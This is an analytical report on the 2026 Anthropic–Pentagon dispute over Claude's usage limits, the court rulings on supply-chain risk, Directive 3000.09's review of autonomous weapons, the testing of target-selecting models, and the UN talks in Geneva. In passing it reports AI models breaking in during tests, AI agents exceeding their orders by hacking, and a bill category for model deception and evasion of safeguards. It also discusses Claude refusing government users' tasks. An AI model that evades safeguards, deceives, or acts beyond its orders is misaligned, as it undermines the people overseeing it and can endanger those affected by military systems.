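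The public evidence for this is indirect and includes the inconsistent answers in Jensen's nuclear scenarios and the break-ins by Anthropic's own models during tests. Neither result measures how often Claude would mistake a bus for a truck, but both make it hard to argue that such a model is ready to launch missiles unsupervised. Whoever wants to give it that job should bear the burden of proof.

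A defender of the department could fairly argue that soldiers make mistakes too, and that a model needs only to do better than the people or narrow software it replaces. But somebody has to measure whether it does, and the correspondence that Lin quotes includes no error rate at which Claude would be ready. The department's testers could have supplied one, but a useful test would have needed both their knowledge of the mission and Anthropic's greater knowledge of how the model tends to fail.

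Amodei wrote that AI makes new kinds of surveillance possible that existing law "was not written to address". A more accurate model would make this problem worse but weaken Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons. Anthropic also defended both limits on principle, telling the court that dropping them would contradict its founding purpose. But it never claimed that the department had to buy Claude, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

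### Two courts and the word "manipulate"

Hegseth based the designations on two laws. Both let the department exclude suppliers that endanger sensitive computer systems, but they define the danger differently and send legal challenges to different courts. Anthropic challenged one designation before Lin in California and the other before the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

| | California, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
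|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who may pose the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Broadest verb in the definition | "subvert" | "manipulate" |
| Is a bad motive necessary? | Yes | No |
| Freedom of speech | The government punished Anthropic for public criticism | The department acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
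| Notice to Anthropic | Should have come before the designation | Prompt notice afterwards was enough |
| Result | Anthropic won | The department won, 2–1 |

Lin read § 3252 as a law about covert attacks, such as malicious code hidden in a component, and not about a supplier that openly insists on a contract term. She also found that the department had broken its own rules, which require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael had written the assessment himself while negotiating with Anthropic. Hegseth's notices to Congress did not discuss milder measures, although the law requires it. The government conceded that no law allowed Hegseth to bar contractors from all business with the company. Lin thought the real motive was to make an example of Anthropic. She had written in March that the department "could just stop using Claude" if it was worried about the chain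 of command, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* reported.

The D.C. Circuit had been more sympathetic to the government from the start, and in April it refused to suspend the other designation while the case went on. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against interfering with how the military obtained AI during a war.

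Its September ruling depended on the meaning of "manipulate" in § 4713, which defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that someone may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product so as to disrupt or "otherwise manipulate" how it works. Anthropic argued that the surrounding words show that "manipulate" implies bad faith. Katsas, writing for himself and Rao, held that the word does not always suggest a bad motive, and that Congress was concerned with what a supplier does to a product, whatever its reasons. He concluded that Anthropic manipulates Claude by deliberately training it to refuse certain tasks. He called this a "certainty", though he did not doubt that the company had "noble intentions".

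He could therefore accept Lin's view that Anthropic had no bad motive and still rule against it. The two courts disagree more directly about why the government acted. Lin relied on the timing of the sanctions, the posts by Trump and Hegseth, and Michael's complaints about Anthropic's "hostile" behaviour in the press. According to the National Law Review, the majority in Washington pointed out that the department had tolerated Anthropic's AI safety advocacy for years and had kept seeking a contract.

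They also give different weight to Claude's refusals. Katsas noted that built-in restrictions had stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users "on more than one occasion". In California, the government stressed the incident at the public-health agency, which was using the commercial version, and Lin found nothing to suggest that the agency was unhappy with how Anthropic resolved it. That incident is weak evidence about how Claude Gov would behave in a war. But Anthropic trains behaviour into its models, and the majority thought it was enough that the company could and would enforce its contract that way.

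Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a general phrase at the end of a list covers only things like those listed before it, so "otherwise manipulate" should mean deceptive or subversive acts. She warned that under the majority's reading the government could brand any contractor a security threat for enforcing a lawful restriction in good faith. As an everyday example, the lawyers writing in the National Law Review say a software company that can cut off a customer for not paying could also "deny" the government access, and one that can send updates could "manipulate" its product.

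The majority has a textual point, since Congress wrote "any person" in this law and "an adversary" in the other. But the breadth of its reading is a serious weakness, because every software company decides what its product will not do, and it is hard to believe that Congress meant to treat that as a supply-chain risk. Frazier (2026) objects in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the court relied on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling, although Congress's own words point to different threats.

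For now, the department can keep Claude out of its systems and out of its contractors' work for it. Lin's ruling still protects Anthropic from the much wider ban on doing any business with military contractors. On 13 October the company asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The America First Policy Institute urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). On 18 November the government did the same, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026). That argument is hard to reconcile with the number of suppliers the ruling could affect. Full-court rehearings are rare, but Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) thinks one is likely here because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.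 In November, the case summary *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (Krumins and Ligon, 2026) still listed the case as ongoing.

### OpenAI's clause on autonomous weapons

OpenAI announced its own deal with the department within hours of the break with Anthropic. According to contract language OpenAI published at the time, the department may use the company's models for all lawful purposes, but the models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control.

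As worded, that limit forbids only what another rule already forbids. No US statute bans autonomous weapons, and Directive 3000.09 allows them after a review. If the directive permits a weapon to attack without a person's approval, so does the contract. The clause could still give OpenAI a claim for breach of contract if the department ignored its own policy, whereas at present only the government enforces the directive. OpenAI also said that the contract refers to the rules as they stood when the parties signed it. If so, the department could not loosen the limit for OpenAI's models just by rewriting the directive.

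On 8 July OpenAI published a more strongly worded statement of national-security principles. It permits "no use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems", as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It also rules out mass domestic surveillance and "high-stakes automated decisions". OpenAI said its contracts with the department include these terms.

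Taken literally, the July clause goes well beyond existing law and policy, because it has no exception for weapons that the directive allows. It would be at least as strict as the limit over which Anthropic lost its place. It also seems to conflict with Hegseth's demand for "any lawful use" in every new contract. The February qualification may still apply, with the July statement leaving it out. Or the department may have objected less to the limits than to a supplier arguing about them in public, which is close to what Lin concluded. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without the full contract.

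Much also depends on the word "direct". If a model picks out a truck and launches a missile at it, it plainly directs the weapon. If it instead ranks ten trucks and narrow software attacks the first on the list, OpenAI could say that the model directed the attack, while the department could say that the model only supplied information. An officer might also tell a group of drones to search a valley and attack any tanks they find, with the model turning the order into code. The drones are autonomous weapons and the model passes them their instructions, but the officer gave the order. OpenAI has reportedly joined a Pentagon contest for voice-controlled drones in a similar role, so the question may soon matter in practice.

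In an internal memo that The Information published, Amodei called the safety measures in the February deal "safety theater". He was writing about a competitor on the day Anthropic lost its biggest military customer, and he may not have seen the whole contract.

### What a developer's limits can secure

A developer's usage limit can take effect long before a law or treaty does. Anthropic's limit applied to Claude on classified networks while Congress was still debating, and nothing in the public record suggests that the department broke it. The company's refusal also forced officials to say publicly what they wanted from AI in weapons. Without the dispute, the demand for "all lawful uses" would probably have stayed in contract drafts.

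But a limit binds only the customers of the company that sets it. Two months after cutting off Anthropic, the department announced agreements with eight other companies. If all the leading developers had insisted on the same terms, the department would have had to accept them, train its own model or use an open-weight one. The developer of an open-weight model has no practical way to enforce a limit once the model is on a military network. Some employees of those companies seem to want a common position. The D.C. Circuit records that employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

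The September ruling makes a common position less likely because companies now risk more by holding out. Katsas's reasoning also counts most against limits that a developer builds into the model, since he treated that training as the manipulation. A cautious company might now put its limits only in the contract, but it would then depend on the customer to obey them and could not detect a breach. Lin's ruling gives some protection to a company that publicly criticises the government, but it doesn't require the department to keep buying from that company.

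Both companies' limits also do not restrict most of today's military use. Under Anthropic's terms, Claude could analyse intelligence and recommend targets as long as a person made the decision. The limit on weapons did not require that person to have enough time or information to disagree. A developer could set a stricter condition, such as a minimum review time or a check against the original images, but it would again have no way to see whether anyone met it.

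Legislation could fix the first of these problems, because it would bind the department whichever model it bought. OpenAI says it supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses of AI, but in late November Broadband Breakfast was still asking which uses the company meant.

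## The Pentagon's review of autonomous weapons before deployment

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 already applies to autonomous weapons, whichever company's model they contain. It requires three senior officials to approve such a weapon before formal development and again before troops use it, unless the weapon belongs to an exempt class. It doesn't ban any weapon or require a person to approve each attack. Because the directive covers weapons rather than models, a general-purpose model can do work quite close to choosing targets before anyone has to ask for approval.

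### Which weapons need senior approval

The Department of Defense's published policy, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023 and replaced a 2012 version. It binds every part of the department, but not AI companies or outside agencies such as the CIA.

Almost everything in the Pentagon's review depends on whether the weapon or an operator selects the target. An autonomous weapon selects its own targets, while a semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group, but the set of all tanks of a certain model is not. A missile is therefore semi-autonomous if an officer sends it at the four tanks beside a bridge, but autonomous if the officer sends it to look for tanks, even if much of the hardware is the same.

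Before formal development, an autonomous weapon needs approval from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. (For a major programme, formal development starts when full engineering work does.) They check that:

- the design lets commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force";
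- the weapon will finish its attacks within the time and area the commander intends, or else stop or ask for further input;
- the design accounts for the risk to people and things that are not targets;
- the developers have planned realistic tests;
- lawyers have completed a preliminary review.

Three officials review the weapon again before it is fielded, this time looking at results instead of plans. The under secretary for acquisition takes the research chief's place in this review. The officials need test data from realistic conditions, including enemy countermeasures, and a completed legal review. Operators must be able to understand the weapon and switch its functions off. Someone must also be monitoring for changes in its surroundings, data or use that could make it fail.

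Breaking Defense (2023) quoted Michael Horowitz, then the official responsible for the policy, as saying that it does not cover the science and technology phase, which includes laboratory work and field experiments. But the directive defines fielding as any operational use, including that of a prototype, so a service still needs approval to send an experimental autonomous weapon into combat.

Four classes of weapon are exempt from the senior review:

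- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks, provided that they select only objects and not people;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels, with the same limit;
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, as some jammers do.

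The Phalanx gun belongs to the exempt class of weapons that defend crewed ships. Exempt weapons still need testing and a legal review. The directive entirely excludes some categories, including mines, unarmed vehicles, cyber tools and software that is not part of a weapon system. The exclusion of cyber tools looks more important than it did in 2023, because the best-documented cases of AI agents exceeding their orders in 2026 involved hacking.

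The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need". The directive doesn't define urgency or say when a waiver expires, and Human Rights Watch (2023) calls the waiver a loophole. But the waiver covers only the senior review, and the weapon must still be tested and reviewed for legality. Human Rights Watch also reports that a department spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had ever been required to go through the senior review. Either nobody had proposed a weapon that needed it, or programmes had designed their weapons to stay within the exempt classes.

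The 2023 version of the Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons added the department's ethical principles for AI and a working group to support the reviewers. The Arms Control Association, a Washington group, thought these changes made the requirements stricter but also gave developers a clearer route to approval. A clearer route is useful if developers would otherwise avoid the review.

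### Whether the directive changed in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the defence secretary to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. No update had appeared publicly by early December. The department may have issued one without announcing it, since a 2023 law requires it to tell the defence committees in Congress about changes to the directive but does not require it to tell the public. The 2023 text is therefore still the best available guide to the rules.

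Trump's order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), could lead to a looser or a stricter directive. It directs agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI, but it also requires AI to be controllable, defined as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and to take corrective action. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the memorandum as a decisive shift from putting governance first to putting speed first. The order does not specify how to change the directive's definitions. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that the definitions need only an update.

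In April, the Pentagon approved a new version of the military's targeting doctrine but did not publish it. Bloomberg reviewed the document, and its report appears in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and suggests that the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems. It also warns of "serious moral and legal dilemmas". A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets.

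That reply describes the department's practice, which the directive would allow to change. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out before the 2023 revision that the policy had never required a human in the loop, and the 2023 text doesn't either. However, a weapon of the kind the doctrine envisions would need senior approval unless it was exempt or the deputy secretary waived the review.

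### One model in three jobs

If an Army headquarters used a general-purpose model to brief its analysts each morning on the night's patrol reports, the directive would not apply, because the software is not part of a weapon system. The headquarters would need the usual security approval for software and would be expected to follow the department's guidance on responsible AI, but no senior official would review the model.

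A few months later, the staff ask the same model to rank twenty vehicles by military importance, and the commander chooses targets from the list. This use still does not require a senior review, and the other checks depend on how engineers have set up the software. If the ranking is a function of a weapon system, the weapon is semi-autonomous. The directive's definition covers weapons that point out potential targets and prioritise selected ones, as long as an operator keeps control over the choice. The weapon then needs testing and a legal review, and somebody has to document why it is exempt from the senior review.

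If the ranking instead appears in a separate program at headquarters, the Army may treat the model as ordinary software, which the directive does not cover, even though the commander sees the same list. Even where the directive applies, its standard of "appropriate" human judgment sets no minimum time for reading the list.

The staff then connect the model to armed drones. The commander marks three trucks on a screen and orders the drones to destroy them, and the model turns the order into flight commands. The drones are still semi-autonomous because a person selected the targets. The Army must test the modified weapon and review its legality, but it doesn't need approval from the three officials.

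The next day the commander tells the drones to search a valley and destroy any truck carrying ammunition. The model now has to decide which trucks qualify, which makes the drones autonomous weapons. The Army therefore needs approval before formal development and again before fielding. The directive expressly covers non-autonomous weapons modified to be autonomous, and it forbids commanders to modify or use a weapon in this way without that approval.

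The rule is clear enough, but the two orders differ by a single sentence, and a language model will accept either. The directive partly addresses this by requiring senior approval for any weapon that has both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes. A strict reviewer would ask for approval if the software could carry out the valley order, even if no one planned to give it, while a lenient one could say that the Army intended the drones to strike only marked targets. The Army could resolve this by building the interface to reject any strike order without a marked target.

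Other uses of the same model would not need the senior review. Drones that carry only cameras are unarmed, so the directive does not cover them. Drones that shoot down incoming drones over the headquarters while an operator watches are probably in an exempt class. If a war has started, the deputy secretary may also waive the review of the valley search.

Suppose the developer releases a new version of the model in the Army's drones, and the Army installs it. If the drones have already been through operational testing, the directive requires more tests to check that the change has not degraded "critical safety features". The Army needs a new senior review only if the algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ", so that the weapon falls outside the earlier approval. The directive doesn't explain how to apply this to a model that a company has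 retrained and sold under almost the same name. The Army makes the first judgment about whether a new review is needed, because it has to submit the weapon for review, but it can ask the working group for advice.

A newer rule could cover part of the change. Since 8 September, a person has had to review and approve any AI-generated change to the department's safety-critical software functions, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Development teams must also record which models and versions they used. If the model wrote the code connecting it to the drones, someone would have to approve that code. But the reviewer would be checking whether the code was sound, and could approve it without considering whether the drones had become autonomous weapons.

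### Thirty thousand clean trials

The directive requires "rigorous" testing, including a search for unanticipated behaviour by the weapon, under realistic conditions and against an enemy who adapts. It sets no maximum failure rate and requires only that the risk of unintended attacks fall to "acceptable levels" while the weapon remains effective.

Suppose the department required a model choosing targets to pick a wrong one less than once in 10,000 decisions. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance equal to 5%. For small failure rates, that value is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After 300 trials without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1%. To show that it is below 1 in 10,000, they need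 about 30,000 trials without a failure. If the model fails once, they need about 47,000 trials in total.

An error rate of 1 in 10,000 is not especially strict for software used on a large scale. At Maven's reported 1,000 recommendations an hour, a model that met the standard exactly would average one wrong recommendation every ten hours.

A test range running 50 live drone trials a day would need 600 days to complete 30,000. Meeting Hegseth's 30-day target for new models would require 1,000 a day. A simulator can easily run that many, but the results apply to the simulated world. If it renders smoke inaccurately, a model can pass every simulated trial and still fail in real smoke.

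The trials also have to be independent. Suppose the 30,000 trials consist of 300 different scenes, each shown 100 times with small changes in the light. If the model handles all versions of a scene nearly the same way, the testers learn little more than they would from 300 trials, and the bound is closer to 1% than to 1 in 10,000.

Changed conditions cause a worse problem, because the bound holds only for situations like those in the test. If 1% of the situations in a war are of a kind the testers never included, such as ambulances covered in mud, and the model gets half of them wrong, those situations alone produce a failure rate of 0.5%, which is 50 times the limit. An enemy will also try to make such situations more common. Once a certain kind of netting has saved a few trucks, other crews will want to hang it over theirs.

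A model update weakens the result in a similar way, because the 30,000 trials tested the old model and retraining can change behaviour that the developer did not mean to change. Testers can run the same trials again, which may be cheap in simulation. They also need new scenes, since a developer who has seen the old ones may have trained the model on them, even by accident. A test of 3,000 new trials would support a bound of only 1 in 1,000.

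Testing can still be useful. A standard of 1 in 100 might be good enough for a drone that attacks radar stations in an empty desert, and 300 varied trials could support it. Engineers can also limit the damage from a failure with narrow software that blocks any attack outside a fixed area. But both approaches restrict what the weapon may do, which gives up some of a general-purpose model's flexibility.

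The department's testing policies have other gaps. *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) describes a review in which the Government Accountability Office (GAO) made 13 recommendations for improving those policies. Trump's June memorandum ordered officials to submit standard methods for testing national-security AI within 120 days and called for a dedicated test range if Congress provides the money.

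### What the auditors found in October

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, examines whether the people building military AI follow the Defense Department's own guidance. It counts 378 uses of AI that the department had reported by February. The guidance includes five ethical principles from 2020, under which the department's AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. In 2021 the department added six tenets for putting the principles into practice. They cover governance, the trust of the troops who use the AI, checks throughout a product's life, the requirements set for each project, cooperation with allies and industry, and staff training.

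The GAO surveyed officials from ten parts of the department about one project each. The projects included tools for recognising targets, processing surveillance and helping with tactical decisions. A majority had taken at least first steps to apply the tenets. But KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, a report by NPR, gives three less reassuring results:

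- Six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in using the project in an operational environment.
- Four said the project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets.
- Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the project after deployment.

The answers on risk are the least worrying, because a team that looks for risks should usually find some, though it is unclear whether the other four teams had looked. The answers on monitoring are more worrying. If the project is an autonomous weapon that needs senior review, the directive requires a monitoring regime before fielding, so a team that answered "don't know" would need to be able to answer "yes" by then. For other projects, the tenets only encourage monitoring. Some of the ten projects were at an early stage, and the GAO selected them from several hundred, so the answers show that these gaps exist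 but not how common they are.

Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the tenets come from a memo and are not a formal instruction. That is true for most military AI, but the directive requires any AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be consistent with the ethical principles and with the department's plan for carrying out the tenets. Oliverio reports that 29 of the plan's 64 efforts remained unfinished in April 2026, four years after the department adopted it.

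Officials told the GAO they were unlikely to fill the seven vacancies in the ten-person office in charge of the tenets during a reorganisation. A council meant to coordinate the work didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Four parts of the department said closer cooperation could have eased problems they had in that period.

The GAO recommended that the department give the council a charter, with defined duties and a meeting schedule, and deal with the staffing shortage. The department agreed to both, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*, but a GAO representative told NPR that it had done neither by 22 October. Eight days is too short to judge the department's response, so two older recommendations, both still open, are a better guide to how quickly it acts. One covers who is responsible for what when offices collaborate on AI, and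 the other covers who must identify the department's AI workforce and by when. The GAO suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out both.

### What Congress has added

Section 1533 of the defence act for fiscal 2026 comes closest to covering the Army headquarters model in its first job, because its common method for assessing AI models will apply whether or not they are in weapons. But the first full round of assessments is not due until January 2028, and by then a model installed in late 2026 will probably have had several successors. The section would be most useful if the department repeated the assessment for each major version and each new use.

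The same act requires the department to notify Congress when it waives the senior review. The deputy secretary can still grant waivers, but has a reason to use them sparingly if each must be explained to the armed services committees. An earlier law requires yearly reports to Congress through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The public may learn little from these notices and reports, because the committees can receive them in classified form.

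The main argument for putting the review into law is that a new defence secretary could rewrite the directive, as Trump's order shows, while only Congress can change a statute. The autonomous weapons provisions in the drafts of the fiscal 2027 defence act were still under negotiation in July. Senator Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act would go further than the directive by requiring human authorisation before an autonomous weapon kills.

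Two other Senate bills address responsibility and reporting. One of them, S. 4697, defines a "designated commander" as the highest-ranking officer in the chain of command over an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. If a final law attached duties to that officer, investigators would know whom to question after a bad strike. The bill's definition of an AI capability covers any AI the department uses, so it would include a model that only writes briefings.

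S. 4656 includes a category called "materially concerning model behavior", which covers deception, evasion of safeguards and "unauthorized autonomous action". A duty to report such behaviour would help with the update problem, because the officials who approved a weapon could learn that its model had started to exceed orders elsewhere and review the weapon again.

### Approval for specific uses

The obvious remedy for the gaps in the Army example is to approve a model only for specific uses. An approval might allow one version of a model only to rank vehicles in daytime drone video for an officer to check. Using it on night video or connecting it to a launcher would require a new approval. The department has accepted this idea in principle, since its reliability principle calls for AI with "explicit, well-defined uses" and for testing within those uses. The directive already ties a weapon's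 approval to missions, surroundings and targets, but nothing comparable applies to a model at headquarters.

The objection is that this would be slow. A headquarters with ten uses for a model that changes six times a year would need 60 approvals annually, and soldiers often discover the best use of a tool only after they have it. In January Hegseth called it unacceptable that the department's staffing and committee cycles take months or years. His new Autonomous Warfare Command will add to the pressure. Vincent (2026) reported on 2 December, in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, that the command's organisers were already working to short deadlines. Delay can also be deadly. If drones attack a base every night, waiting three months for a review of a better defence may cause more deaths than the faults the review finds would have caused.

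Hegseth signed a memo on counter-drone weapons on 28 September that tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a weapon, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Legal reviews should take no more than 10 days once the lawyers have the information they need. When tests indicate a low or manageable risk, officials can give temporary or conditional approval. No service may repeat a safety review for the same system and the same use unless a material change creates new risk.

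That last rule works only if someone has written down the system and its use, so it assumes approval for specific uses. It would save a lot of time for a radar or a net gun, which stays the same for years. It would save less time for a general-purpose model if every new version counted as a material change. If new versions didn't count, the department would be relying on tests of a model it no longer used.

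Besides review, a basic fault discovered late can delay a weapon, because the programme has to redesign equipment it has already begun to build. The title of the GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) suggests that requiring mature technologies could help the department deliver weapons rapidly. This evidence comes from weapons in general, and software is easier to fix than a ship. But a software fault that makes drones attack the wrong trucks would probably ground all of the drones until someone understood it.

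The strength of the objection depends on the use. For morning briefings, a short test and a record of the model's version are probably enough, and a full review would waste time. For the search of the valley, the approval should specify the area, the types of truck and the version of the model, and it should lapse if any of them changes. The Army could avoid much of the delay by leaving the approved version on the drones while its analysts switch to the new one.

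## The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09 binds only the US armed forces, and the United States can rewrite it. States are trying to agree on wider rules in Geneva, under a treaty called the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In September 2026 a group of government experts adopted a common, non-binding text on autonomous weapons. On 21 November the treaty's 128 parties gave themselves two years to develop an international instrument, but they did not decide whether it would be binding. The experts' text would cover a general-purpose model that selects targets and sends weapons to attack them without a person's approval, but not one that recommends targets to an officer.

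### The Convention and its consensus rule

The Convention dates from 1980 and restricts weapons that cause excessive injury or strike soldiers and civilians alike. Its detailed rules are in separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and other arms, and each protocol binds only the states that accept it. The 1995 protocol banning lasers designed to cause permanent blindness is an encouraging precedent, because states agreed to it before armies had brought such weapons into wide use.

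The parties have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. They decide by consensus, so a single objection can stop a proposal that every other state supports. Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025) names India, Israel, Russia and the United States as the main states that have repeatedly blocked proposals to negotiate a treaty. Some states have also prevented substantial debate at past meetings by refusing to confirm the rules of procedure or by keeping observers out, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*.

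The consensus rule keeps the countries with the most advanced weapons in the talks. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting in September, Britain's delegate calls the Convention "uniquely suited" to this work. Russia's delegate says that discussing the issue anywhere else would be counterproductive. Russia has an interest in that view because it can block a decision in this forum but not in the General Assembly.

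In 2023 the parties gave the expert group three years to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". This wording let supporters and opponents of a treaty work on the same document. The chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, drew up a "rolling text" and revised it over 30 days of formal meetings and many informal ones.

### Prohibit some weapons, regulate the rest

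Most states that want new rules favour prohibiting autonomous weapons that people cannot control or whose effects they cannot predict, and regulating all the others. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, and Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), proposed this in a joint appeal in 2023. Human Rights Watch's *Protect Humanity from Killer Robots* (2023) reports that they asked for a treaty by 2026.

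The regulations would limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks, and would require human supervision. The Phalanx gun would probably meet these requirements, because it fires only at incoming objects near one ship while the crew watches. A drone that hunts for enemy fighters across a province for a week would probably meet none of them.

A general-purpose model is harder to classify. Suppose an army uses one to control drones that search a single valley for two hours and may attack only tanks, while an operator can recall them. This meets the usual limits, but someone could argue that the system belongs among the prohibited weapons because the model's developers cannot fully explain its outputs. Whether it does depends on how predictable a weapon has to be, and a treaty would need to set a standard or leave each state to choose its own.

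ICRC (2026), a working paper for the experts, proposes two stricter rules. The first would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people directly, and the second would allow other autonomous weapons to attack only "military objectives by nature". A tank is a military objective by nature, but a civilian truck becomes a military objective only through its use, such as carrying ammunition. An autonomous drone could not attack that truck under the second rule, even if its model could tell what the truck carried. The rule would remove many of the judgments that a model is most likely to get wrong, but it would also give up one of the main benefits Boulanin hopes general-purpose models will bring, the ability to interpret a scene.

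Existing law does not require either rule, since soldiers may lawfully attack enemy soldiers and trucks full of ammunition. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that the duty to distinguish fighters from civilians limits when and where armed forces may use autonomous weapons, but cannot justify a blanket ban on existing or near-future ones. This is a good objection to banning all autonomous weapons, but a weaker objection to the two-part approach, which consists largely of limits on when and where they may be used.

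### The text of September 2026

The experts reached consensus overnight, after their last session officially ended on 4 September. The text they agreed on is weaker than the draft they started the week with. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal* (2026), the transcript of the previous day's meeting, records why the chair, Robert in den Bosch, removed one paragraph. Some delegations would not accept "shall" because it is treaty language, and he thought "should" might weaken duties that states already have. Austria's delegate said the paragraph had dealt with manufacturing, among other issues.

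More changes to the text followed, and Austria later complained that a few delegations had introduced "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. Nicole van Rooijen, who runs the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, said the text had been "substantially diluted in the last hours", according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. Austria still called the agreed elements a solid basis for a treaty.

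The text affirms that international humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons. Its related prohibitions probably add little to existing law. Türkiye put on record that it understood each "must" in the text to reflect an obligation that a state already had. The UN General Assembly had also reaffirmed, in resolution 80/57, that states must not use any weapon that cannot comply with humanitarian law. There is therefore no specific ban on general-purpose models, and each state decides whether its model can distinguish fighters from civilians well enough.

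### Which weapons the definition covers

According to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), the experts defined lethal autonomous weapon systems as one or more weapons that can work together to identify, select and engage a target with force, without human intervention. A United Nations transcript records that in den Bosch read out the understanding the group had worked from hours before the adoption. The definition depends on what a system "is capable of" doing. The group had considered basing it on a weapon's purpose or primary function but did not.

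In den Bosch also explained an exception for a "specific group of targets" that the people planning or carrying out the attack have chosen. The exception makes nearly the same distinction as Directive 3000.09, so a weapon given only a category of target still meets the definition.

The emphasis on capability suits general-purpose models. In the earlier example of an Army headquarters, the same drones could attack three trucks that a commander had marked or search a valley for ammunition trucks to attack. A lenient reviewer under the US directive could accept the Army's assurance that it would give only the first kind of order. The assurance would make no difference under in den Bosch's reading if the drones could still carry out the second kind. The Army could take the drones outside the definition by adding software that rejects any strike order without a marked target, because the system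 as a whole would then be unable to carry out the second kind of order.

But a chair's spoken explanation has less authority than the text. Türkiye called the definition descriptive and noted that it does not prejudice future understandings, so states may reopen the point.

A model that commands other weapons can also fall under the definition. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* quotes the chair's June draft, which referred to weapons and "functionally integrated technological components". Under that wording, the model doesn't have to be on board the weapon. If a server at headquarters picks out trucks and sends drones to destroy them, the server is part of the weapon, just as the drones' cameras are. The definition probably doesn't apply if the model only translates an officer's order to attack three marked trucks, because the officer has selected the targets.

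A model that advises is outside the definition because a person selects the target. The Lieber Institute article calls it striking that the group debated for two years whether to include the word "identify" but paid little attention to what selecting a target means. Suppose a model ranks a thousand vehicles and an officer approves the first ten without opening an image. The officer has formally selected the targets, even though the model did nearly all the work of choosing them. *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems* (Conn, 2025) warns that decision-support systems may lead to many more civilian deaths and still escape attention if the debate stays on lethal autonomous weapons. This is the largest gap in the text for general-purpose models, because advising is the military role they already have.

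### Control and human judgment

The text requires "control and human judgment" to ensure that attacks comply with the law. Because "human" comes before only "judgment", a state could argue that software keeping a drone inside a fixed area provides the control, and that a person exercised the judgment when planning the mission the day before. Human Rights Watch's statement to the experts, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), had strongly recommended attaching "human" to both nouns.

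Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, reports that American delegates rejected the term "human control" in March and proposed referring to good-faith human judgement and care instead. In September, according to Reuters, the United States was still seeking flexibility on human judgement.

Human Rights Watch lists four means of control in the July draft:

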